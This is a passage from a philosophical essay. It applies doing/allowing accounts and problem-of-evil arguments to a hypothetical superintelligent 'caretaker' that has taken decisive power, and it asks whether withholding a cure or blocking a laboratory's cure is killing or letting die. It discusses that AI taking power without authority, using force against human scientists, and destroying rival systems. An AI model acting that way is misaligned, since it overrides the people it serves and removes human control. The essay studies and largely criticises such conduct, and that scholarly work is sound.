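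Warren Quinn thinks the important question is whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction. Withholding is an inaction, while blocking the laboratory is an action. But he thinks an object can also act on someone's behalf. Suppose a passenger on a train sees a person tied to the tracks and could stop the train, but lets it run on because she wants to reach her destination. Quinn thinks she kills the person, because the train is acting as her agent. If she had some other reason for not stopping it, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, she would only be letting the person die.

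Quinn's complication separates two holding policies that both withhold the cure. A caretaker committed to non-intervention doesn't mind if human scientists end ageing, but one committed to freezing the pattern of births and deaths does, because it needs people to go on dying at the usual rate. The comparison with the train is imperfect, since the caretaker didn't choose ageing the way a passenger chooses to board a train. Still, a caretaker that relies on ageing to keep the population as it was is closer to Quinn's passenger than to a bystander.

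Jonathan Bennett distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways the agent could have behaved. The agent does harm if most of those ways would not have led to the harm, and allows it otherwise. A gardener who pours salt on a slug does harm, because most of his alternatives would not have harmed it. If he leaves the slug in the path of a car, he allows harm, because most of his alternatives would have left it there too.

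Great power does not change the result of the count, because it gives the caretaker more ways to do everything else as well as more ways to save the woman. The caretaker could design bridges, prove theorems or move asteroids all day, and the woman would die during nearly all of these activities. She survives only if the caretaker does something that gets a particular drug into her body, so withholding the drug still counts as allowing harm.

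Power does change the result for some other harms. In an example of Quinn's, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry makes a movement of any kind. Almost everything Henry could do would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry counts as doing harm if he lies still. Suppose two armies are about to fight, and both are so afraid of the caretaker that any sign of activity from it would send them home. If it stays still, Bennett must say that it counts as doing harm to those who die. Most people would say that it let the armies fight, just as they would say that Henry let Bill die, and many philosophers take this kind of case as a reason to reject Bennett's account. But staying still does look like doing harm in one of Bennett's own examples, where an agent finds himself sitting on someone's chest and stays there until she suffocates.

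In a 2015 book, Fiona Woollard returned to Foot's sequences and asked what makes an agent's behaviour part of the sequence leading to a harm rather than a background condition for it. She distinguishes substantial facts, such as someone pushing a rock, from non-substantial ones, such as nobody catching it. On her account, an agent does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects its behaviour to the harm. The absence of a barrier is normally non-substantial, but it can become part of the sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim.

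Whether the caretaker does harm or allows it therefore depends partly on ownership. On the usual view of property, the caretaker's unreleased cure doesn't belong to the woman, so withholding it counts as allowing harm. If she has bought a course of the laboratory's drug and the caretaker destroys it, the caretaker has done her harm, because the drug was her own protection.

On all four accounts, withholding counts as allowing harm rather than doing it. Critics who claim that this distinction doesn't exist for a very powerful agent are therefore wrong about the case that matters most to defenders of non-intervention. Their better argument is that the distinction doesn't matter.

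### Does the line carry moral weight?

In 1975, James Rachels compared two men who each set out to kill a young cousin. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels thought Jones behaves no better than Smith, and concluded that killing isn't worse in itself than letting die. When typical killings are worse, something else must explain it. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he drew the same conclusion about people who spend money on trivial things instead of famine relief.

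Several philosophers have objected to generalizing from the bath case. Kagan, himself a critic of the doctrine, objects that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are equivalent. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith if that would somehow bring the boy back to life, but not to kill Jones for the same purpose.

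Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. A police officer needs less justification than a neighbour to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a neighbour, and may be worse. Similarly, killing might need a stronger justification than letting die, even though Smith and Jones, who have no justification, are equally bad. If this is right, the doctrine does little to excuse a caretaker that lets people die for a poor reason.

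Bennett did not think his own distinction mattered morally, because it is hard to see why the number of alternatives with the same result should affect how bad an act is. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid. A man can easily refrain from killing anyone today, but he can't save everyone who is dying. Where killing and letting die are equally easy to avoid, Bennett saw no moral difference. They are almost equally easy to avoid for a caretaker with a finished cure, so on his view its passivity is no excuse. He also thought only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like "I had nothing to do with it".

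In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, Jeff McMahan (1993) did more than most to sharpen the distinction between killing and letting die, but he also had doubts about it. He imagined an agent who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. If the agent lets them die, one more person loses an entire life, and McMahan found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than all the good in that life.

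The most developed defence of the doctrine starts from the idea that people's bodies belong to them. Quinn argues that if others could rightly kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over what happened to his body. It would belong to the community, which could use it for the greatest overall benefit. Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why rights against harm deserve priority over rights to aid, since favouring rights that concern the upper half of the body would give people a say just as well. Woollard answers that owning something requires two protections. Other people must not intrude on it by causing harm, which supports a constraint on doing harm, and the owner must not have to put it at everyone else's disposal, which supports a permission to allow harm.

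### What power takes away

Most people who fail to prevent a death have an excuse. They couldn't have prevented it, they didn't know, or preventing it would have required a great sacrifice. In the example, a caretaker that withholds the cure has none of these excuses, much as an omnipotent and omniscient God has none. The caretaker may also be the only agent that has the cure, so it can't assume that someone else will help.

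The doctrine is distinct from these excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that saving someone is sometimes easier than avoiding killing someone. Throwing a life preserver takes no effort, but a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to stop his light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. So a defender of the doctrine could accept that the caretaker has no excuses and still think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

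But the permission to allow harm is weaker for a caretaker than for a person. Woollard argues that people have that permission because their bodies and belongings are their own. A caretaker holds its power in trust, so very little of what it uses is its own in that sense. Kamm similarly defends letting die on the grounds that the victim loses only a life she would have had through the agent's help, and that the agent avoids interference with itself. The first point is true of the woman if the caretaker has the only cure, but the second is hard to apply to a machine built to act for others. Kamm has also noted that reasons based on an agent's personal point of view might not apply to machines without subjective experience.

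The constraint on doing harm is just as strong for a superintelligent caretaker, because it protects victims, and they need at least as much protection from a powerful machine as from a weak one. If the caretaker were allowed to kill one healthy person whenever this would save two, everyone's life would be at its disposal, as Quinn feared, and it would have the power to act on that permission.

The doctrine ranks harms when they conflict, as in Foot's example of the driver and the tide. If the caretaker could make the cure only by killing a hundred people, the doctrine would be a strong reason to withhold it. But the cure in the example is safe, and the caretaker can give it to a willing patient without harming anyone, so the designers would need some other reason to withhold it. They could say that the caretaker doesn't know what people would want on reflection, or that a system with unfinished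 goals shouldn't make large changes. Those reasons might be good, but someone who rejects the doctrine can use them just as easily.

### Blocking a rescuer and withdrawing help

Blocking and withdrawing are harder to classify, because the agent acts but doesn't touch the victim. In one example philosophers use, someone jumps from a burning building, a firefighter sets up a safety net, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. In another, a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away 10% of the man's income to save lives in a poor village. If he phones to stop the payment, he seems only to let people die.

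McMahan holds that removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either needs further contributions from the agent or isn't working yet. The enemy didn't provide the net, so he kills the jumper. The man on the phone was going to provide the money, and it hadn't reached anyone yet, so he allows harm.

Withdrawing a treatment can therefore be either letting die or killing. If the treatment is a monthly infusion and the caretaker stops making it, the caretaker lets the patients die, because the protection came from the caretaker and needed its continued work. The same is true if it recalls vials that it has shipped but nobody has used. If the treatment is a single injection that permanently repairs the patients' cells, and the caretaker releases a virus that undoes the repair, it kills the patients, even though it gave them the extra years.

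A caretaker that has started to help may therefore be less free to stop than it was not to start. A designer who wanted the caretaker to avoid doing harm might prefer monthly infusions to permanent repairs, because stopping the infusions later would not count as killing in McMahan's sense. This is an unattractive reason to give people a treatment that keeps them dependent.

Blocking the laboratory's cure is harder for the caretaker to defend on McMahan's test, because the caretaker didn't provide the cure and so can't claim to be taking back its own help. McMahan does let one agent act on behalf of another, or as part of a team. For example, a second firefighter may move the first one's net to save five people instead of one. A caretaker might say that it holds power on behalf of humanity, including the scientists, so it may block their cure. But the firefighters share a purpose, while the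 caretaker is using force to stop scientists who want to release the cure.

Matthew Hanser puts cases like this in their own category, *preventing people from being saved*. He thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but is worse if the agent doesn't own the resources the victim needs. Timothy Hall likewise thinks the wrongness of denying someone a resource depends mostly on who has a right to it, which he considers partly a political question. Under current law, the drug belongs to the laboratory or its customers. A caretaker could change the law, but it would be circular for it to transfer ownership of the drug to itself and then say it was only withholding its own property. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a middle category. They think an agent should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

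Samuel Rickless offers the best defence of the caretaker. He treats every removal of a barrier to an existing threat as allowing harm, and thinks that the enemy's malice distorts people's judgement about the net. On his view, a passer-by who moved the net to save five others would only be letting the first person die. The caretaker has no malice and ageing is an existing threat, so Rickless would presumably say that blocking the laboratory allows deaths without causing them. But the passer-by saves five lives, whereas the caretaker may be preventing nothing more definite than social upheaval. The general rule is also doubtful, because nobody thinks a gunman merely lets his victim die, even though, as Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out, pulling the trigger of many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier.

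On most of these views, guarding and freezing can involve something worse than allowing harm, because either policy may require the caretaker to suppress a human cure. People who accept the doctrine have more reason to object to this than people who reject it. Even the minimal exception for rival superintelligences raises the same problem. If a rival would have cured ageing, a caretaker that destroys it has blocked a rescuer. Destroying it may still be right, because the rival might also have killed everyone, but that defence depends on the size of the danger and can't rest on the caretaker's passivity.

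### Does taking charge create a duty to aid?

Even strong defenders of the doctrine think some people have a duty to help. A parent who lets his child starve can't say he was merely a bystander. If taking power makes the caretaker something like a guardian, withholding the cure may be wrong even though it counts as allowing harm.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule make an argument of this kind about governments in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005). They accept, for the sake of argument, a study's estimate that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders. Suppose that officials can choose between two packages of criminal penalties, identical except that one includes capital punishment. If the estimate is right, more people will be murdered under the package without it. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that officials who choose that package can't call the additional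 deaths an omission, because a government must always have some criminal justice policy.

Sunstein and Vermeule give the example of an absolute monarch who defines homicide, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes prison terms. When her subjects kill each other, she claims that she is free, as a private person, to stay out of it. Sunstein and Vermeule call this farcical, because she has already set the rules that help determine how many people die.

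Sunstein and Vermeule also consider three reasons why the distinction between acts and omissions might make sense for private individuals. People who harm others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help. A general duty to assist would badly restrict people's liberty. And a legal system that tried to assess the consequences of every omission would soon be overwhelmed. They argue that these reasons lose their force for officials. For example, a minister can't complain that her liberty suffers when citizens ask her to prevent occupational deaths.

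A caretaker has more control than any monarch, and the argument about liberty seems even weaker for a machine. The argument about overwhelming complexity is also weaker, because a superintelligence could assess far more omissions than a court. But a related argument still partly holds, because a simple rule against large interventions might have better results than case-by-case judgement if the caretaker's judgement is unreliable.

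The monarch example doesn't fit every holding policy. The monarch wrote the rules under which her subjects kill each other, but nobody decreed that people age. A strictly non-intervening caretaker has decisive power, but it resembles a monarch who has taken the throne and issued no decrees. Calling its conduct a "policy" shows that somebody must justify it, but not that letting the woman die is the same as killing her.

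Carol Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, gives a similar reply about executions. She regards the deterrence studies as highly suspect, but her main objection is moral. She accepts that governments have special duties but denies that this makes a murder they failed to deter equivalent to an execution they carried out. An execution is a purposeful killing. It is also a punishment, and Steiker argues that capital punishment involves failures of proportionality, equality and dignity that have no counterpart in ordinary regulation. She also warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning could justify executing innocent people, or the innocent relatives of offenders, if that deterred enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience*, a later reply, similarly objects that their logic would license many other injustices by the state.

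Steiker's reply convincingly limits what a caretaker may do to people. A caretaker shouldn't kill a dictator's children to deter other dictators, even if that would save more lives than it took. But her reply doesn't justify withholding the cure. She objects to purposeful killing by the state, and releasing a safe drug to volunteers involves no killing. She also grants the premise about special duties, the part of Sunstein and Vermeule's argument that counts against withholding.

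It remains unclear how a caretaker would acquire such a duty. Sunstein and Vermeule mention one familiar route, that a party who helped to create a danger has a duty to deal with it. The caretaker didn't create ageing, but it might have removed other protections against it. Suppose medical researchers close their laboratories once a superintelligence arrives, because they expect it to do their work better. Ten years later, the woman has no cure developed by human researchers.

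Jason Hanna's work on people who can still undo their own harmful acts suggests how strong this duty might be. In one case, an agent has poisoned a teapot, and her victim will drink from it unless she warns him. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five drowning strangers instead, but she must not drive over an unconscious person to reach him. On this view, her duty is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue but weaker than the duty not to kill. If human research into ageing ended because a caretaker arrived, the caretaker might have a duty of roughly this strength to replace what people lost. The analogy is loose because the researchers stopped voluntarily, perhaps without the caretaker asking them to.

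Control can also create a duty without any consent. A kidnapper has no right to keep a prisoner in his cellar, but while he does, he must feed her. A caretaker that took power without authority therefore can't use its lack of authority as a reason to let people die, at least where its control stops them from helping themselves.

A defender might answer that a trustee should preserve an estate and not spend it before he has instructions. This is a fair account of trustees who look after money, which will still be there when the instructions arrive. It fits less well when the beneficiaries are dying. A guardian misunderstands his job if he lets a child die of a treatable infection because he is waiting to learn what she would want as an adult.

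### The Paralysis Argument

A defender of non-intervention could also argue that the doctrine counts against almost any action. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) claim that anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm should try to do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and present it as an objection to the constraints, but a caretaker's designer might be tempted to accept it.

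The argument begins with the side effects of ordinary acts, such as driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person comes to exist. MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen estimate that an act which affects 700,000 days of people's lives has probably changed one conception, since people have about one child each over a lifetime. The new person then affects other conceptions and much else. An average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so every hundred additional motorists have roughly one fatal accident. Over centuries, a single drive to buy milk may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

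The deaths and the rescues don't cancel out if harming counts for more than benefiting. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Someone who shakes the box gains a dollar, but while a low roll saves a life, an average or higher roll kills someone. People who accept the usual constraints on harming don't think the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. They would refuse to shake the box, but driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble.

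The argument also needs the claim that saving someone, rather than allowing someone else to save them, earns no extra credit comparable to the extra blame for causing a death. Otherwise, the credit for the lives an agent saves might balance the blame for the deaths it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen support this claim with a case in which an agent can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. She should obviously let the five be saved.

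Suppose, for illustration, that causing a death counts 2 against an act, allowing a death counts 1 against it, and a life saved counts 1 in favour, whoever saves it. If an act will lead to N unforeseeable deaths and N unforeseeable rescues, its side effects count −2N + N = −N. If the agent stays still, it merely allows a comparable number of deaths and rescues, which count −N + N = 0. An act that foreseeably saves B lives is then justified only if B is greater than N.

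The cure has a very large B, but N grows in proportion to it. Every person who lives longer will affect traffic, conceptions and elections for the rest of her life. If each life saved leads on average to k unforeseeable deaths and k unforeseeable rescues, then N = kB, and the total value of releasing the cure is B − kB. That is negative whenever k is greater than 1, however many people the cure saves. On these assumptions, the doctrine would require the caretaker to let the woman die.

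MacAskill and Mogensen consider several ways supporters of the constraints could answer their argument. One is James Lenman's suggestion that effects no conscientious person could foresee are morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability could separate the relevant effects from the irrelevant ones, since a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be too large to ignore when a million are. Lenman's suggestion would in any case exclude fewer of a superintelligent caretaker's effects, because the caretaker foresees more of them.

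An agent also can't escape responsibility for harm just because other people freely do it. Most people think it wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if a competitor would otherwise sell them. A chain of causes too complicated to trace doesn't excuse the agent either. If someone presses a button knowing that this will start a machine with millions of unknown parts and leave a member of the audience dead, he has killed that person.

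A more promising way to avoid the paralysis appeals to risk. A woman driving to the supermarket doesn't expect to make any particular person worse off, since she is as likely to help each future stranger as to harm him. Charlotte Unruh's *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends the constraint along related lines. To block the paralysis, the constraint must give extra weight to doing harm only where an agent's behaviour raises somebody's risk of harm, as judged in advance.

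MacAskill and Mogensen had already described a problem case for this idea. A town considers buying a computer-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong, even though everyone in the town may be safer on average. People who don't share that intuition can accept the escape, and it seems the most natural one for ordinary drivers. But the escape would cover fewer of a caretaker's acts, because the caretaker can often tell whose risk will rise. For example, a caretaker that cures a dictator can foresee that his political prisoners will be in greater danger.

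MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to act for the sake of the very long-term future. The argument depends on weighing a foreseeable short-term benefit against enormous long-term effects. Someone who works to prevent human extinction is aiming at the long term too, so the comparison no longer automatically favours inaction. But this justifies only acts with a long-term purpose, so a person would have to devote her entire life to posterity, which MacAskill and Mogensen admit is extraordinarily demanding.

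A caretaker has no private life to give up, so the escape demands little of it. It could permissibly guard against catastrophes and run the extrapolation procedure. Whether it could also release the cure would depend on how the cure affected the long-term future, and saving the woman for her own sake would not be enough. A reader who thinks that saving her should be enough has a reason to reject the Paralysis Argument or the doctrine it starts from.

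A designer who accepts the argument will still find it hard to base a holding policy on it, because a caretaker can't stay still in the required sense. By taking power, it changes what billions of people talk about that evening, and so probably affects almost every conception from then on. It also has to study people in order to run the extrapolation procedure. MacAskill and Mogensen observe that a person could avoid further effects by sealing herself in a bomb shelter, but she would first have to travel there and buy provisions. A caretaker would have the same problem on a larger scale. Guarding and freezing make the problem worse, since they require the caretaker to intervene for years.

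Staying still might not count as allowing harm. One particular history unfolds only if the caretaker does nothing, so on Bennett's account the caretaker makes that history happen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the caretaker need not make each event within it happen. Suppose staying still leads to three events, and every alternative leads to exactly two of them, with each pair equally common. Each event would have happened under two-thirds of the alternatives, so the caretaker merely allows it. But no alternative leads to all three, so the caretaker makes the combination happen. A caretaker who doesn't intervene could therefore be responsible for a whole history while only allowing each death in it. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that this idea is hard to grasp.

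Using the Paralysis Argument to defend waiting has a more basic problem. A caretaker waits so that it can eventually reshape the world according to the verdict, and no act would have larger unforeseeable effects. If such effects make it wrong to cure a woman of 84, they also make it wrong to carry out the verdict, unless the verdict's long-term purpose justifies them. In that case the designers have accepted that a good enough purpose can justify disturbing the whole future, and they have to explain why saving people alive now isn't one.

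## The same question in arguments about God and evil

Philosophers of religion have argued for much longer about an agent that could prevent anything. The *problem of evil* is the difficulty of reconciling an all-powerful and wholly good God with a world full of suffering. Samuel Lebens's review *Could A Good God Permit So Much Suffering?* (2025) quotes J. L. Mackie's 1955 version, which has three claims: God is omnipotent, God is wholly good, and evil exists. Any two of them seem to rule out the third. Many believers reply that God allows evil for a good reason but never does it. They therefore need the same distinction between doing and allowing that a defender of non-intervention needs, but for an agent even more powerful than a caretaker.

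### Whether God can merely allow harm

Daniel Lim thinks this reply fails. In *Doing, allowing, and the problem of evil* (2017), he argues that the leading accounts of doing and allowing have serious problems when applied to human beings, and worse ones when applied to God. For example, an account that treats allowing as inaction has to explain what it would mean for God not to act. Lim can picture this only by imagining God asleep or in a trance. Otherwise, he thinks, God refrains from one action by performing another.

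Lim also argues that the distinction has no moral significance when applied to God, and that it matters instead whether God treats a person only as a means to an end. In Lim's example, a dentist performs a painful procedure on his son, who has tooth decay. The dentist does harm, but he doesn't use his son merely as a means. Lim concludes that people who think God does evil are no worse off than people who think he only allows it.

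The result of Lim's test depends on why the caretaker withholds the cure for ageing. If it is only afraid of making a mistake, it isn't using the woman of 84, because its plans would go just as well if she recovered some other way. If it wants to keep the population stable, it is using her, because her death is part of the plan. She is unlike Timothy in both cases, because he benefits from his treatment and she will be dead before the verdict arrives.

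Andrew Loke (2018) replied to Lim in *On the Doing-Allowing Distinction and the Problem of Evil*. He admits that philosophers disagree about what causation is, but denies that this makes the distinction impossible to draw. His own version relies on agent causation, the theory that free agents originate their actions. An agent does harm by originating the series of events that leads to it, and allows harm by failing to stop a series it didn't originate. Someone whose houseplant dies because he didn't water it over the holidays has allowed it to die.

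Lim adopts the view that God actively brings about everything that happens. Loke's main objection is that God would then also bring about the intentions of someone who tortures a child for fun, and so would be the originator of evil. Loke thinks that a good result can justify the pain a dentist causes, but that an intention to torture is evil whatever results from it. He prefers a view that goes back to the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, in which God knows what every free person would do in any situation, chooses which situations to create, and lets people act.

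This complaint has less force against a caretaker, because it didn't create the cruel people in the world. It didn't originate anyone's ageing either, so withholding the cure counts as allowing harm on Loke's test. But the test may be too lenient on a machine. The freedom Loke has in mind makes a person the first cause of his decisions, and a computer program arguably lacks it. If everything a caretaker does traces back to its designers, it originates nothing, so on this test the designers do the harm and the caretaker does none, even when it destroys a laboratory's drug.

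### Adding intention to the account

Ryan Kulesa (2023), in *The doing/allowing distinction in the divine context*, thinks Lim gave up too quickly on counterfactual accounts, which look at what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. On Kulesa's definition, God brings about an event if three conditions hold:

- God performs an action that is sufficient for the event, and the event occurs.
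- If God had performed no such action, the event would not have occurred.
- God intends the event to occur.

God allows an event if it occurs, he could have prevented it but didn't, and he doesn't intend it.

Kulesa includes intention because the other two conditions alone would imply that God, having created the universe, brought about everything in history. If Suzy throws a rock at Billy, for example, they would imply that God brought about Billy's injury, because Suzy would not have existed without the creation.

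He uses "intend" in a narrow sense, based on an example from Frances Kamm. A woman gives a party so that she and her friends can have fun. It will leave a mess, and she wouldn't give it unless she expected her friends to feel indebted and help her clean up. She relies on their feeling indebted, but that isn't her goal. Similarly, God might establish laws of nature that leave a man paralysed, and plan to make use of his paralysis by healing him, without having established the laws in order to paralyse him.

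Critics often reject counterfactual accounts because of cases like that of Franz, the SS officer whom Hans was ready to replace. Kulesa replies that God can't have such a substitute. Nothing happens unless God allows it, so nobody else can cause an event that God has acted to prevent, such as the fall of a tree. Kulesa also answers Lim's point about inaction. Saying that God doesn't do something means only that he could do it and doesn't, so there is no need to imagine a trance.

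Saint Augustine's theft of some pears is a harder case. God might have commanded Augustine in a dream not to steal them, and Augustine might have stolen them anyway. In that case, it seems false that God would have prevented the theft by acting. Kulesa answers that God counts as acting to prevent something only if he knows the action will succeed.

The reply about Hans mostly applies to a caretaker too, because one with decisive power can stop any human substitute. But the caretaker can't always know that a warning or a treatment will work, so it may try to prevent a harm and fail.

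Kulesa's condition about intention doesn't fit a caretaker well. He accepts that human agents bring about harms they don't intend, as when a military drone aimed at terrorists kills civilians nearby. He requires intention in God's case because believers want to rule out the possibility that God brings about evil, and he doesn't claim to have proved the requirement. We aren't entitled to assume that a caretaker brings about no evil. If it suppresses a laboratory's cure to prevent social upheaval, and thousands of people die as a result, it is in much the same position as the people who launched the drone.

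Intention can also count against a caretaker. On Kulesa's account, God could apparently bring about an event by holding back in order to make it happen. A caretaker that withholds the cure to freeze the pattern of births and deaths would then bring about the deaths. Kulesa leaves open whether bringing about harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

### A God who only keeps the world in existence

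Kulesa was also answering Sümer Şen (2022), who argues in *Doing, Allowing, and Occasionalism* that God does, rather than allows, the suffering in the world even on *mere conservationism*. On this view, God gives things their own causal powers and then only keeps them in existence. If a robber shoots a guard, the robber directly causes the injury, while God preserves the robber, the gun and the guard. On a rival view, *weak occasionalism*, people cause only their decisions, and God directly causes everything else, including the movement of the robber's finger. Matthew Shea and C. P. Ragland had argued that mere conservationism is morally preferable because it lets God allow suffering without doing it.

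Şen applies three accounts of doing and allowing to a God who only conserves the world. On a simple counterfactual account, God does the harm because nobody would have suffered if he had not created and sustained the world. On Foot's account, he does it because he keeps every harmful sequence going by preserving the people and things involved. On Bennett's account, he does it because most of the ways he could have acted would not have led to this suffering. For example, he could have made a world of lifeless planets, or no world at all.

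Şen then argues that the distinction would make no moral difference even if it did apply to God. He imagines a Killer who wants to shoot a Victim. Both are too ill to survive without help. A Provider condemns the plan but values free choice, so he gives the Killer life support, food, firearms training, a gun, bullets and a driver. He also keeps the Victim alive, even for some time after the shot, so that the Victim suffers before dying. In another version, the Killer is paralysed, and the Provider presses the Killer's finger on the trigger. Şen thinks the Provider is equally bad in both versions.

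The example is convincing about the Provider, but he makes special deliveries for this particular murder. Someone who runs the water supply for a whole city, including its murderers, is a closer match for a God who sustains everything. Most people would not think this person was as bad as the man who pushes the finger down, though they might blame him if he knew about a murder and could easily have prevented it by cutting off the water to one house.

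A caretaker that practises strict non-intervention sustains nothing, so Şen's argument doesn't apply to it. The woman would age the same way if it vanished. Şen notes that when someone lets a patient die, the patient would normally have died in that person's absence too. He uses this to argue that we can't simply transfer ordinary intuitions about letting die to God. They transfer to a caretaker much more easily, which helps defenders of non-intervention. They would lose this advantage if people came to depend on the caretaker. A caretaker that runs the power grid and the farms also supplies a dictator's secret police, and the more it knows about their plans, the more closely it resembles the Provider.

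Guarding is a stranger case. Suppose the caretaker stops a virus that would have ended civilisation in year one, and in year three a man murders his wife. Without the caretaker, both would already have been dead and the murder could not have happened, so on the simple counterfactual account the caretaker did the harm. That is hard to believe, as is the claim that a surgeon kills everyone her patients go on to murder, so the case is better evidence against the simple account than against guarding.

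### Sterba's argument and Mooney's defence

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), James Sterba asks what a good and all-powerful agent would have to prevent. He limits the question to the last stage of serious wrongdoing, such as the moment before a torturer begins. He grants that God might respect freedom by not interfering with people's thoughts, intentions and initial steps, or with minor wrongs.

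People sometimes have to allow one terrible thing to prevent another. For example, a rescuer may be able to save five people from robbery and assault only by leaving two others, farther away, without help. Sterba argues that God would never be "causally stuck" like this, because he could save all seven. Sterba also argues that if logic prevented God from saving everyone, God would be less powerful than human rescuers, who lack only the causal means, such as time or strength.

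Sterba proposes three requirements that he thinks everyone should accept:

- Prevent the horrendous consequences of wrongdoing when this is easy and violates nobody's rights.
- Don't permit them just to give people goods they would morally prefer not to have, such as the opportunity to console a rape victim.
- Don't permit them to provide goods that nobody has a right to, when there are countless unobjectionable ways to provide those goods.

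Sterba argues that a good and all-powerful God would follow these requirements, so no one would suffer horrendous wrongs. People do suffer them, so he concludes that no such God exists. Critics reply that his principles, applied consistently, would require God to remove every evil, leaving people with few serious moral choices and little chance to learn the consequences of their choices.

A caretaker can be forced to allow some harms, whereas Sterba's God can't. In its first week it might have enough medicine for only one continent, or be able to stop a massacre only by provoking a nuclear war. But once it has a finished cure and years to distribute it, it isn't forced to let people go without. The three requirements are about wrongdoing and don't cover ageing directly, but a non-intervening caretaker that lets a warlord starve a city would violate them.

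One way to resist Sterba is to deny that God has moral obligations. *Is God Morally Obligated to Prevent Evil?* (Huffling, 2021) discusses whether God has any. This reply wouldn't help the designers of a caretaker, who have obligations even if their machine has none.

Justin Mooney, in *The Non-Consequentialist Argument from Evil*, accepts for the sake of argument that God has obligations. He considers *side constraints*, which forbid some acts and omissions even when they would lead to a greater good. In an example from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, parents torture their five-year-old daughter and shut her in a freezing privy all night. Mooney thinks a bystander who can save her must do so, even if her suffering would produce a greater good. If God is under the same constraint, a greater good won't excuse him either. Mooney tries to show that God can create and sustain this world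 without violating any side constraint.

He begins with a button that starts a universe much like this one, with about as much good and evil. He thinks pressing the button is permissible. He also thinks it is permissible to choose a universe in which a man will someday fall in front of a runaway trolley and so save five people, although it is wrong to push a man in front of one to save five.

To explain the difference, Mooney uses the philosopher David Lewis's observation that the Big Bang is a cause of every death but didn't kill anyone. Similarly, someone who introduces two friends who marry and have a daughter doesn't kill the daughter, even though the introduction is a cause of her eventual death. Lewis argues that an agent kills only if the chain of causes is fairly robust, so that small changes in circumstances would not have broken it. Mooney has doubts about this explanation, but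 he thinks constraints on doing harm may cover only acts such as killing and torturing, and that creating a universe isn't such an act.

If he is right, this weakens the Paralysis Argument, which counted against the cure all the deaths that would eventually follow from changes to traffic and conceptions. A caretaker that releases the cure doesn't kill those people, any more than the man who introduced his friends killed their daughter. The caretaker's foresight complicates this answer, because Lewis thought that an agent can kill through any chain of causes robust enough to predict. On his view, a superintelligence could kill in many more ways than a person can. Mooney disagrees and says that even if God had shown him the daughter's whole life in advance, he would not have killed her by introducing her parents.

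Sustaining the world is harder to defend, because God is then involved in each evil as it happens. Mooney imagines someone holding down a second button for billions of years to keep the laws of nature operating. This person stands near the tortured girl and could save her without letting go. Mooney thinks that someone who holds the button and doesn't save the girl allows the abuse but doesn't take part in it. He suggests that the laws' continued operation counts as a background condition in Woollard's sense, which breaks the chain between the button and the abuse. Şen's application of Foot gives the opposite result.

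Mooney also thinks that the person holding the button ought to save the girl. He extends Woollard's idea that people's duties to help are limited because their bodies belong to them to explain why God may do otherwise. He suggests that the world belongs to God and depends on him so completely that God is morally free to do nothing beyond sustaining its laws. Mooney calls this proposal ambitious, and he still needs another reason why a perfectly good God doesn't help anyway.

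A caretaker can't claim the same freedom, because the world doesn't belong to it or depend on it to exist. Its position is like that of the person holding the button, who Mooney says should intervene.

Taking power could add to a caretaker's duties too. Luke Maring, in *A new problem of evil* (2012), argues that authorities must protect their subjects from certain evils, a duty that goes far beyond a stranger's duty to help when helping isn't too hard. The blog post *Maring on Evil and God's Authority (Part Two)* (2013) reconstructs the argument so that it covers anyone who has or claims authority. A caretaker that only watches may not have this duty, but one that orders a laboratory to stop selling its drug is claiming authority.

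### Reasons for permitting evil as reasons to wait

The most familiar reason for God to permit evil is that he values people's freedom to choose, even when they choose wrong. This gives a caretaker a good reason to stay out of elections and marriages, but not to withhold the cure, since nobody chooses to age and a dead woman can't choose anything. The reason is limited even for wrongdoing, because stopping a torturer at the last moment leaves him free to form his plans. In *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, Yishai Cohen (2025) argues from the assumption that morally innocent freedom is valuable. If it is, people could have some valuable freedom, such as a choice between two harmless careers, without being able to do anything terrible.

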